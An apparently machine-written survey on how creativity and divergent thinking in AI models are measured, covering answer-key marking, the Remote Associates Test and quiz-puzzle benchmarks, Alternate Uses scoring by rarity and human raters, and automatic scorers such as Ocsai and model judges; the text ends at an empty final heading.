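# Evaluating creativity and divergent thinking in AI models

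## What a creativity test asks for and what an answer key can score

Creativity evaluation tests AI models on tasks with many good answers, such as listing uses for an object, writing a story or proposing an experiment. Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) instead have one correct answer to each question, and a program counts how often a model's answers match. Researchers who measure creativity in AI have taken many of their tasks and most of their vocabulary from psychology.

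Psychologists usually call a product creative when it is new and appropriate to the task. Runco and Jaeger traced the history of this "standard definition" in 2012 and found that psychologists had used it, often tacitly, since the 1950s. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which is worthless, and a brick wall, which is not new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense" as an early version of the definition. It also lists "useful", "effective", "worthwhile" and "fit" as words psychologists have used for the second requirement.

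The definition leaves open for whom the product must be new. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz had also invented it, because Newton did not copy. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Some philosophers reject the requirement that the product be valuable. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they have suffered much, and argue that it may be creative even though it is no good even for torture. Test designers generally require only that an answer be "appropriate to the task", meaning that it does its job, whatever its moral worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 38% of one sample of creativity studies in psychology journals explicitly defined creativity.

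### Divergent and convergent thinking

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford drew the other distinction these tests are based on. His team had built selection tests for pilots during the Second World War, and the obituary *J P Guilford 1897 1987* describes him as particularly aware that conventional intelligence tests did not measure creativity. In 1950 he called for research on creativity in his presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

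Guilford and Hoepfner's *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* defines divergent production as generating information from given information, with the emphasis on "variety and quantity of output from the same source". Convergent production emphasizes reaching a unique or conventionally accepted best outcome, and the given information probably determines the response completely. Psychologists now usually call these divergent and convergent thinking. For example, thinking of titles for a story is a divergent task, while putting three events into the order in which they must have happened is a convergent one.

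In the Utility Test, which has become the standard illustration of the field, a person lists uses for a common brick and for a wooden pencil. The list is scored for fluency, which is the number of uses, and flexibility, which is the number of times the person moves to a different class of use from one answer to the next. "Build a house, build a barn, build a school" scores three for fluency and zero for flexibility, while "build a house, hold down a tarpaulin, break a window" scores three and two. A related test, Alternate Uses, rules out the object's ordinary use from the start. Researchers later gave versions of it to language models.

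Convergent thinking can also be creative, so creativity is not the same as divergent thinking. Guilford and Hoepfner classified one ability to find new uses for objects as convergent production. In the test for it, a person picks which of five objects, or parts of objects, would serve a stated purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some problems have correct solutions which people reach only by thinking in new ways. An answer key can score such problems well, but it is harder to use for divergent tasks.

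### How an ordinary benchmark marks an answer

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes marking as deciding whether a response R belongs to the set A_Q of correct answers to a question Q. For 17 × 24, the set contains only 408, so a program can compare the response with the stored answer character by character, a method called exact match. Other mathematical answers have infinitely many equivalent forms (1/2, 0.5, 2/4), but a program with the rules of algebra can usually recognise them as the same answer.

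When the wording of answers varies more, a language model can compare them with the answer key. The marking instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, tell the model to check the response against a "precise and unambiguous" stored answer, and not to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer. This makes sense when the question has one answer and the only doubt is about notation.

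For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can list every answer in A_Q. Multiple choice avoids this problem by offering one correct option among several wrong ones, so the marker only has to check which option the model picked. But this changes the task from producing a correct answer to recognising one.

Chandak and colleagues measured how large that change is. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing between two options would give 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten would give 10%. On hard mathematics problems that exist in both formats, they also measured how well each marking method agreed with the true marks for a model's free answers, using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and most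 of its errors came from giving the model credit for problems it could not solve without the options. The score was 0.97 when the model answered freely and a second small model compared its answer with the stored one.

When a multiple-choice question has one right answer, evaluators can remove the options and score the model's own answer against the key. Multiple choice is a bigger problem for creativity tests, because whoever writes a clever option has already done the inventing. Removing the options doesn't make these tests scorable with a key, because they have no single right answer.

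### Five uses for a brick

Suppose a benchmark asks for a use for a brick, and its answer key lists three: build a wall, prop a door open, and weigh down papers. Here are five invented responses.

| Response | Mark against the key | What a reader would probably think |
|---|---|---|
| Prop a door open | Right | Works, very common |
| Stop letters blowing off a desk | Wrong by exact match, right if the marker allows paraphrase | Works, common |
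| Put it in a toilet cistern so that each flush uses less water | Wrong | Works, less common |
| Grind it to powder and mix a red paint | Wrong | Works, unusual |
| Stir it into tea as a sweetener | Wrong | Unusual, does not work |

A strict marker awards one point out of five and a lenient marker two, but both give the cistern and the paint the same zero as the sweetened tea. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in factual questions. Two people asked to name three cities in Europe can both be right without naming any of the same cities, and the paper labels such responses "alternative-correct". A longer answer key would help with that question because an atlas lists the cities of Europe, but there is no equivalent reference for the uses of a brick. Any list of uses will also tend to leave out the unusual answers, which a creativity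 test is meant to find.

If the benchmark's author hears about the cistern and adds it to the key, the response earns its point, but only because somebody had the idea first. A key can reward only known answers, so a model that worked out the cistern trick for itself gets the same mark as one that learned it from its training text. Some creativity benchmarks therefore count a solution as novel if it differs from their stored answers. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which combines eight existing creativity tasks, does this with one set of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. This is possible because a marker can check separately whether the new solution works.

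The longer key also produces a tie between the doorstop and the cistern, which now have one point each, although most people would call the cistern more creative. Partial credit does not separate them. Yotkova and colleagues consider accept-or-reject marking too coarse and replace it with eight classes, ranging from exact answers through partial ones to contradictions. Exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers all share the top of this scale because it measures correctness, and they are equally correct. Ranking them by creativity requires a second scale for novelty, and an answer key contains no information about novelty.

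A single answer cannot show how varied a model's answers are, however well it is marked. Suppose two models are each asked for one use for a brick, and both say "doorstop". Asked a hundred times, the first may say "doorstop" every time while the second gives forty different uses. Hou and colleagues treat novelty and diversity as separate dimensions for this reason, since a model can produce many distinct but ordinary answers, or repeat one startling answer. Guilford's test-takers showed their range by writing a list, but a benchmark that collects one response per question and marks it right or wrong does not measure that range.

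### Scoring without a stored answer

A task can have countless right answers and still be easy to mark. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. A program can look for the loop directly, which is simpler than checking whether the graph matches a stored one. Nobody has a comparable procedure for "appropriate and surprising use of a brick", so researchers either ask people to rate the answers or use one of two automatic substitutes.

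One substitute relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Software computes them so that similar meanings are close together, with "brick" nearer to "mortar" than to "jealousy". Semantic distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Distance is a plausible measure of novelty but a poor measure of appropriateness, because an unsuitable use for a brick, such as sweetening tea, can also be far from "brick". Comparing embeddings is also a poor way to measure correctness. When Yotkova and colleagues tested BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of a response and a stored answer, it ranked pairs of responses correctly 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

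The other substitute is a model judge, a language model instructed to score answers or choose the better of two. It can read a whole story and apply a written standard, but it has biases, including sensitivity to the answers' order and length. Judges also differ in severity. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found in *AGC-Bench*, a large collection of creativity benchmarks in a common format, that GPT-4.1 mini was much more lenient than Gemini 3 Flash. Another reason for caution is that, on the mathematics problems of Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the true marks at 0.98 when it could compare each response with a stored answer, but at 0.72 when it had to judge the response unaided, as a judge of creativity usually does.

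Rater agreement is how closely independent judges' scores for the same answers match. For numerical ratings, researchers report a correlation, which shows whether the judges' scores rise and fall together, or an intraclass correlation, which in its stricter form also drops when one judge consistently scores higher than another. For categories, they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree on 90% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Yotkova and colleagues had people relabel 1,638 answers that a largely automatic process had already sorted into the eight classes, and obtained a kappa of 0.779, or 0.879 when near misses counted as smaller errors.

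Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users say it measures. Agreement between judges does not guarantee validity, since two judges who both favour long answers will agree closely while measuring length. Researchers commonly check validity by correlating the score with an outside criterion, such as experts' ratings of the same work or a person's record of creative achievement.

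Researchers have built many tests from these parts. To assemble AGC-Bench, Beaty and colleagues searched 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025 for benchmarks that involved either answering a task with several valid solutions or judging creative work. They used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, which left 683 papers. After checks for public data or code, human review and merging duplicates, 497 distinct benchmarks remained. Removing general language and vision tests left 432. The first release includes 78 datasets, 67 of them text-only, and scores each with the method from its original paper. For 24 of the benchmarks, that method is a model judge.

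## The Remote Associates Test and puzzles with one right answer

Some creativity tests ask for a single correct answer that is hard to find but easy to check. The best known is the Remote Associates Test, which the psychologists Sarnoff and Martha Mednick first published in 1959. The test-taker sees three words that seem unrelated and looks for a fourth that links them. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *cream*, *skate* and *water*, where the answer is *ice*.

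### Mednick's theory and test

Sarnoff Mednick thought people are creative when they combine ideas they already have into something new that is useful or meets a requirement. The more remote the ideas are from one another, the more creative the combination. He explained differences in creativity by how strongly people associate one idea with another. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair". For some, this association is so strong that few others come to mind. Mednick called this a steep associative hierarchy. In a flat hierarchy, the common associations are only a little stronger than the unusual ones, so the person is more likely to reach a remote idea.

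Each of the test's two adult forms has 30 items and a 40-minute limit, and the score is the number of correct answers. In a good item, the strongest associations don't help. *Cottage* may suggest a house and *Swiss* the Alps, but the word that goes with both of them and with *cake* is "cheese". The answer can be linked to each clue in a different way. For example, "match" is the answer to *same*, *tennis* and *head* because things that match are the same, people play tennis matches, and a match has a head. In 2003 Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman published 144 problems with more uniform links, in which the answer always forms a compound word or phrase with each clue.

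The scores are consistent. Mednick reported a reliability of 0.92 for students at a women's college and 0.91 for men at the University of Michigan. These are Spearman-Brown coefficients, which estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its parts, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Nobody has to judge how creative an answer is, which avoids the disagreements between raters that affect other creativity tests.

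### The case for keeping a key

The psychologist Arthur Cropley's "In Praise of Convergent Thinking" (2006) defends the kind of thinking these items require. He argued that creativity involves both generating novelty and evaluating it, and that people who only generate variety may produce ideas that are new but useless. Convergent thinking lets people find out which ideas fit. Someone solving a remote-associates item both generates and evaluates, since they have to think of candidate words and reject those that don't fit all the clues.

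A second argument is that the creative step is finding the connection, and an answer such as "ice" only shows that the solver found it. Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) call this "process creativity" in *CresOWLve*, a benchmark of quiz puzzles. The answer is not meant to be a creative product, as an unusual use for a brick is, so if an item really has one answer, a key can record whether the solver found it without any measure of novelty.

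Checkable outcomes also let researchers train models without asking people what they find creative. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three small models on the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words while avoiding others. "Platform", for example, might link a chair, an altar and a stage. The reward depended on how many targets another model could pick out. After training, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, although most gains were small. Its accuracy on the Remote Associates Test rose only from 34.3% to 35.1%.

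### When a second answer fits

All of this assumes each item has only one answer, which is difficult to guarantee. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, built a Dutch test much like Mednick's, in which three clues describe different senses of one word. One item asks for a car model, a type of aircraft and a wild animal. The stored answer was *eend*, the Dutch for "duck", but the model GPT-5.6 Luna answered "jaguar". Van Noord and Voors accepted this answer and thought it fitted the car and the animal better than their own.

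They started from 97,707 Wikipedia pages and kept 222 puzzles, checking each by hand for obvious alternative answers. They then reviewed every answer marked wrong for three models and one person, and 532 other wrong answers that occurred at least six times across all their experiments. Seven of the 200 test items had a second acceptable answer. For three of these, it was only a plural or verb form of the stored word, so four items (2%) had a truly different one. This is a minimum, because the experiments produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check them all.

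The error is small, but it mainly affects the best solvers. A weak Dutch model, Fietje 2 Instruct, gave 188 answers that the original key marked wrong, none of which was a good alternative. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 28 such answers, three of which were good alternatives. As models approach full marks, faults in the key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. With the corrected key, Sol scored 88.8%, compared with 54.0% for people and 59.2% for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

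Another approach is to check the links as well as the answer. In a word-guessing game described in *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026), the model must explain how each clue leads to its answer, and a model judge checks every step for factual accuracy and sound logic, which can catch lucky guesses. But the judge is instructed to fail any step that relies on a marginal meaning of a clue or needs more than two layers of inference. In Mednick's theory, remote links are the creative ones, so such a strict judge could penalize the creativity the test is meant to measure.

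### Three puzzle benchmarks for language models

AI researchers have extended the format from three words to larger puzzles, such as those from *Only Connect*, a British television quiz in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four and then name what connects each group. The puzzles contain deliberate red herrings. In one, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst as the name of a gay village. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur et al., 2023) collected 618 of these puzzles and tested models on 494. GPT-4 solved seven at best, while the show's contestants had solved 285.

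To test how much the red herrings mattered, they swapped groups between walls to reduce misleading overlaps, and GPT-4 solved up to 68 walls. When they built walls from simple categories and synonyms with no red herrings, it solved up to 471, though these walls also required much less cultural knowledge. Models have since become better at this kind of puzzle. On the *New York Times* game Connections, which also has 16 words in four groups, Deshpande and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B solved 51% of puzzles completely before they trained it and 47% afterward.

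Naming the connections was harder to score than the grouping. Exact match gave no credit for "Made from rubber" when the answer key had "Made of rubber". Alavi Naeini and colleagues therefore also measured shared words and similarity between embeddings. But "Bridges in London" scored only 0.31 on the embedding measure when the key had "Thames bridges", below the 0.5 they took as a sign of a correct answer.

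BRAINTEASER avoids such problems with multiple choice. It consists of lateral thinking puzzles, which can be solved only by dropping a natural assumption. A cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for two days and leaves on Wednesday, which is possible because Wednesday is his horse. Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *BRAINTEASER*, offered four options for each puzzle, including "None of the above". ChatGPT chose correctly on 63% of puzzles about situations and 53% of puzzles about words, while guessing would give about 25% and people scored about 92%. (A benchmark of mathematical and logical puzzles in *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) has the same name.)

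CresOWLve's 2,061 puzzles come from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz show in which a team of six has a minute to agree on an answer. The puzzles combine general knowledge with an unexpected connection. One puzzle describes a gift that French craftsmen made for Thomas Jefferson from African materials. Two pieces are missing, perhaps because somebody removed them to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. A model guessed chains and shackles, but the answer is the two kings from a chess set.

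Ismayilzada and colleagues scored the answers by exact match and also with GPT-4o as a judge, which saw the stored answer, any known alternatives and an explanation. These are some of the results in English:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Exact match | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (high) | 51.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (medium) | 35.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (adaptive) | 19.4% | 31.3% |
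| GLM-5 (adaptive) | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 17.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (no separate reasoning) | 13.4% | 25.0% |

The marking method changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 ranks fifth of these six models by exact match but second when marked by the judge. Even when a puzzle has one agreed answer, exact match can measure how a model phrases it.

### Leaked puzzles and familiar tricks

Old puzzles are widely available online, usually with their solutions, so a model may have seen them in training. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested this on 580 questions that Gemini-3.1-Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. They showed the model each original question among reworded copies and asked it to pick the original. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, which is good evidence that it had seen many of the questions. They had selected the questions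 the model was most likely to have seen in training, so the 73% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

They reply that memory cannot explain the main results. GPT-5.4's exact-match score in English rose from 9.4% to 17.8% when the model was allowed to reason for longer, although its training data had not changed. This is only a partial answer, since longer reasoning might also help a model recall something it has seen.

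Rewriting the puzzles is a more direct check. Jiang and colleagues made two variants of each, a paraphrase and a new story with the same trick, such as a pilot whose aeroplane is called Tuesday. On the situation puzzles, ChatGPT did slightly better with the new stories (68%) than with the originals (61%), which simple memorization would not produce. But it solved all three versions of only 40% of the puzzles, compared with 89% for people. The check is weaker for later models because *SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024) reissued the same puzzles for a competition, with a training set.

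A model can also learn to expect a trick in any riddle. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 91.1% of questions correctly when they contained a trick but only 43.5% when they did not, and in 68% of the cases without a trick it still reasoned as though there were one. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored only 59.7% on the 149 puzzles of *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests whether resemblance to familiar puzzles misleads models. A high score on ordinary riddles may therefore reflect a habit of looking for tricks rather than the more impressive ability to notice when an assumption must be dropped.

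### Finding the answer by elimination

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice lets a model reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Their wrong options make this easier because each one changes some detail of the story but leaves the contradiction in place. A careful reader can reject "he stays in bed for two days", for example, because it doesn't explain Wednesday. A solver who rejects all the wrong options this way can answer correctly without thinking of the horse.

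The puzzles were multiple choice partly because a puzzle may have several correct explanations. In a small trial without answer options, people scored 2.64 out of 5 and language models scored 2.62. The large human advantage in the main results may therefore reflect skill at choosing explanations more than skill at inventing them, although the trial was too small to be conclusive.

One remedy is to make "None of the above" the correct answer some of the time, as BRAINTEASER does for 6% of its questions. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) goes further with general multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing the correct option in every question, and reports strong effects on 16 models. This change stops a model from recognizing an answer it has memorized. It is less suitable for creativity items, because a model can earn the point by rejecting the listed options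 without coming up with an idea of its own.

It is better to remove the answer options, as the Remote Associates Test and CresOWLve do, so that models can't answer by elimination. Elimination is still possible in the *Only Connect* walls, where the clues left after finding three groups must form the fourth, but the model still has to name the connections itself.

### Knowledge and general reasoning

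The most serious objection is that these puzzles measure knowledge and reasoning more than creativity. Blaine Worthen and Philip Clark raised it in 1971, when they concluded that Mednick's test measured sensitivity to language more than creative potential. Among AI models, accuracy on the test rises steeply with size. Deshpande and colleagues measured 6%, 11% and 34% for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Schapiro and colleagues found that the scores mostly track general capability. Solvers also need to know British popular culture to identify some *Only Connect* groups, such as female Radio 1 DJs.

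A simple search program can also do well. Van Noord and Voors gave one the Wikipedia descriptions behind 2,087 candidate words, and it solved 69% of their puzzles by matching the clues to the text. People solved 54% without the descriptions, so the program had an unfair advantage. Still, its success shows that a solver who remembers the right descriptions may not need a creative leap.

Defenders of the format can reply that creative people also depend on knowledge, and that a test can allow for it. Ismayilzada and colleagues compared their puzzles with 352 questions from the same quiz that needed only facts. After they balanced the two sets for difficulty, every model did worse on the creative questions, by 6 to 17 percentage points in English. This suggests that making the connection adds difficulty beyond knowing the facts. But the division between the sets is rough. GPT-4o sorted the questions,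 and when two of the researchers relabelled 50 of them, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55).

They also tried a tighter control that asked for the same answer in two ways. A literal question named two prizes and asked who won both, and the model correctly answered Günter Wallraff, a German undercover journalist. An obscured version described a man who "masks himself" to unmask the world and hinted at the people the prizes are named after. The model answered Subcomandante Marcos, the masked Mexican rebel, so it could recall the right answer but did not connect the clues to it. Only seven of 100 candidates passed this filter, and people have not yet checked them. Because the filter keeps only questions that one model fails, a fair test would need other models. An obscured description may also fit more than one person, so these items would need the same search for second answers as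 the Dutch puzzles.

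## The Alternate Uses Task and scoring by human raters

Guilford's Alternate Uses Task asks for as many uses as possible for an object such as a brick, usually within two or three minutes, whereas a Remote Associates item should have only one good answer. The American psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance adapted the task for his Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, replacing the brick with tin cans and books, which are more familiar to children. Scorers assess the answers to both tests for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

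### One list and four scores

*Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* applies many scoring methods to one invented list of uses for a cardboard box. Two of the thirteen entries don't count, because "feed the box to your car" is nonsense and "growing vegetables in it" repeats "flowerpot". Here are the other eleven, with the share of an imagined group of 143 people who gave each answer.

| Use | Category | Share of people | Rarity points | Rating (1–5) |
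|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerpot | Growing | 10.5% | 1 | 3 |
| Shelter for cavies (guinea pigs) | Animal shelter | 31.5% | 0 | 2 |
| Lampshade | Furniture | 4.9% | 2 | 4 |
| Chair | Furniture | 20.3% | 0 | 2 |
| Sled | Transport | 2.8% | 3 | 4 |
| Plate | Household | 4.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Sieve, when drilling holes in it | Household | 0.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Basketball hoop | Games | 0.7% | 4 | 3 |
| Sailing boat | Transport | 2.8% | 3 | 2 |
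| Play hide-and-seek | Games | 23.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Tool to measure a room | Education | 0.7% | 4 | 5 |

This person scores 11 for fluency. Guilford's method measures flexibility by counting switches between categories, including the returns to transport and to games, which gives 8. Another common method counts the different categories and gives 7.

Elaboration is the amount of detail in an answer. *Exploring the effect of microdosing psychedelics on creativity* gives a point for each detail, so using a brick to stop a door slamming in the wind earns two. The sieve would get a point for its drilled holes, and bare answers such as "chair" would get none. The scorer would have to decide whether "for cavies" is a detail.

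Originality traditionally means statistical rarity. The rarity points in the table follow a scheme that Cropley published in 1967. An answer earns four points if fewer than 1% of people gave it, three if fewer than 3% did, two if fewer than 5% did, and one if fewer than 15% did. The list scores 23 under this scheme. The microdosing paper gives two points for answers given by up to 1% of people and one point for those given by up to 5%, which would make the total 10. Another old method counts only answers that nobody else gave, and produces a score of 3.

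### What rarity depends on

An answer's measured rarity also depends on how many people took the test. Suppose 10.5% of people would think of "flowerpot". If someone in a group of ten gives that answer, the chance that none of the other nine does, so that it counts as unique, is 0.895⁹, or about 37%. In a group of 143, the chance is almost zero. Fixed percentage thresholds help, but only if the group is large enough to estimate the percentages. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates that researchers need at least 200 people to show that an answer given by 2% of the group is really below a 5% threshold.

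Language models make the choice of comparison group harder. If a model suggests the same odd use in every run, that use is common among the model's answers but may be unique among people's, so the model's originality score depends heavily on which group is used.

Adding up rarity scores also rewards long lists. In one common method, each answer scores one minus the share of people who gave it. Almost a quarter of people said "play hide-and-seek", yet it scores 0.762, only a little less than the sieve's 0.993. The whole list scores 9.96, but eleven dull answers, each given by a fifth of people, would still score 8.8. Dividing by the number of answers removes this advantage but penalizes people for including ordinary ideas. Leaving out the chair, the guinea pigs and hide-and-seek would raise this person's average from 0.91 to 0.97.

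This matters a great deal for models, which can easily write long lists. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Campidelli and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to 81 Italian psychology students and to ChatGPT-4o in 81 separate chats. The students averaged 15.6 uses for a shoe and a fork combined, and the model averaged 43.8. The students had three minutes for each object. The model received the same instruction, but nobody could enforce the limit.

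### Asking judges instead

Rarity cannot distinguish a clever answer from a merely odd one, so most researchers now use ratings. The best-known procedure is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. A researcher collects works of one kind, such as poems, and asks several experts, in this case poets, to rate how creative the works are compared with one another. The judges work alone, and the researcher gives them no criteria or training. If the judges agree, their ratings count as a measure of creativity, on the principle that experts can recognize creativity in their own field.

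These ratings apply only to one set of works and one panel. A poem that stands out among dull ones may look ordinary among better ones. This is a problem for AI benchmarks, which need scores that stay comparable as new models appear.

Amabile advised using judges with at least some formal training and experience in the field. Researchers have often relaxed this rule, but *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution* (Baer, 2008) argues that they had little evidence for doing so. Amabile's own correlations between experts and other judges were 0.44, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.80. The highest was between poets and students of English literature, who are not really novices. Agreement among novices doesn't show that they agree with experts. Baer compares this to film prizes, where directors and the public might each agree among themselves and still choose different films.

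The usual method for alternate uses, which Paul Silvia and colleagues proposed in 2008, departs further from Amabile's. Trained raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for how uncommon, how remote from everyday ideas and how clever it is. Baer objects that trained raters will agree because they have learned the same instructions, so their agreement reveals little about creativity. The criticism is fair, but it is easier to apply to poems than to uses for a brick. Baer isn't sure who would be an expert on those uses, and allows that the right judges might be psychologists who study divergent thinking, or even novices.

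### How well raters agree

Raters usually agree fairly well when scoring this task. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, two trained raters' originality scores had intraclass correlations of 0.69 to 0.78, depending on the object. When they sorted answers into categories, their kappa was 0.76 to 0.85.

Averaging scores from several raters makes them more reliable. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.661 for a single judge and 0.854 for the average of three. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so the second figure follows from the first as 3 × 0.661 / (1 + 2 × 0.661) = 0.854. Averaging reduces the effect of each judge's quirks, but not of any bias the judges share.

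Agreement can also be much lower. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of the task in which people agreed at only 0.39 on Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, that means two people put a pair of answers in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

High agreement between raters can also be misleading. The two raters in Domanti and colleagues' study reached 0.93 after intensive training, but they gave 94% of all answers a score of 2, so their scores may show very little about how most answers differ.

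### Scoring only the best answers

Silvia and colleagues also asked people to mark their own two best ideas, and scored only those. Everyone then has the same number of scored answers, so a long list doesn't automatically raise the score, and the raters have less to read. The person with the cardboard box picked the flowerpot (rated 3) and the measuring tool (rated 5), for an average of 4. All eleven answers average 2.9. If the researcher had picked the two highest-rated answers instead, the average would be 4.5.

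The gap between 4 and 4.5 reflects the person's judgment of their own ideas, so Baer objects that the method mixes evaluation with divergent thinking. Using the raters' scores to pick the best ideas avoids this, but then a long list helps again because it offers more chances of a high score. Best-answer scores also use less data. *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away* found that these scores could still be more precise than averages if the statistical analysis also used the weaker ideas, and it recommends keeping all of them.

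### Ocsai and other trained scorers

Scoring the 4,813 answers in Domanti and colleagues' data with two raters takes almost ten thousand judgments. This is expensive, and raters get tired and have personal tastes. Many researchers now use Ocsai (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence), which Peter Organisciak and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes an object and a use and returns an originality score from 1 to 5. The first version was GPT-3 fine-tuned (trained further) on 27,217 human-rated answers from nine datasets. Later versions use newer models.

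Open Creativity Scoring, the project's website, reports a correlation with human raters of up to 0.81 and describes this as close to the limit set by how well the raters agree with each other. Semantic distance, the older automatic method, reached about 0.20 in the same line of research. At a correlation of 0.81, the two sets of scores share about two-thirds of their variance (0.81² = 0.66), which is good enough for many studies of people.

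Ocsai's correlation of 0.81 on human answers is weaker evidence about how well it scores answers from models. Ocsai was trained on answers that people wrote, and a scorer can rank those well but score text in a different style inaccurately. For example, if Ocsai added half a point to every machine-written answer, this correlation would not change, but any comparison between people and models would be wrong.

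*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the students' and ChatGPT-4o's answers. Ocsai's correlation with the human raters was 0.59 for the students' answers and 0.28 when the model's answers were included. The shortfall from 0.81 may be partly because the raters gave nearly every answer the same score and because the answers were in Italian. The average scores are more informative. The researchers divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half, separately for each scorer. They then had the automatic scorers rate each answer twice, once in full and once cut down to its core idea.

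| Author of the answers | Human raters, full | Ocsai, full | Ocsai, core idea | ChatGPT-4o, full | ChatGPT-4o, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More creative students | 2.11 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 2.87 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.62 | 2.46 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

When full answers were scored, both automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o first, while the human raters ranked the more creative students first. When only the core ideas were scored, the automatic scorers also ranked these students first, although the difference was marginal for Ocsai. A third scorer, CLAUS, a different kind of model trained on 136,621 rated answers in twelve languages, showed the same pattern. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* uses Ocsai and CLAUS together on people's answers to avoid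 the errors of either one. Combining them would not have helped with machine-written answers, since both erred in the same direction.

Credit for detail seems to explain this effect better than the self-preference bias that Domanti and colleagues describe. CLAUS is not a version of ChatGPT, and the effect disappeared without the added detail. In an earlier study, Tang and colleagues also found that Ocsai's bias toward ideas people had written with ChatGPT shrank considerably once they controlled for length.

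Shortening answers is an imperfect remedy. Arora and colleagues, who devised it, reduced one model's answer to "Portable Zen Garden". The full answer described filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and adding a rake made of toothpicks, and those details surely held some of its originality. In their study, the models' core ideas still scored higher on Ocsai than the students' did. Neither of Domanti and colleagues' papers had people rate the shortened answers, so human raters may also give credit for length.

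General-purpose models are not yet a good substitute for trained scorers on this task. Wang and colleagues had four models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score originality directly. Agreement with human ratings was 0.27 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more. A small model fine-tuned on rated answers reached 0.69. In Wang and colleagues' own method, one model extracts evidence from the answer and another scores only that evidence. This method reached 0.74, but the improvement over fine-tuning was not statistically significant.

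Using a model judge for all four scores can make even the fluency score uninformative. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, wrote 700 questions in the style of Torrance's verbal tests and had GPT-4 rate six models' answers on five-point scales. The models did best on elaboration and worst on originality. On questions about common problems, five of the six scored between 4.88 and 4.98 for fluency, whereas a simple count of ideas could have distinguished them.

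### Why comparisons with people disagree

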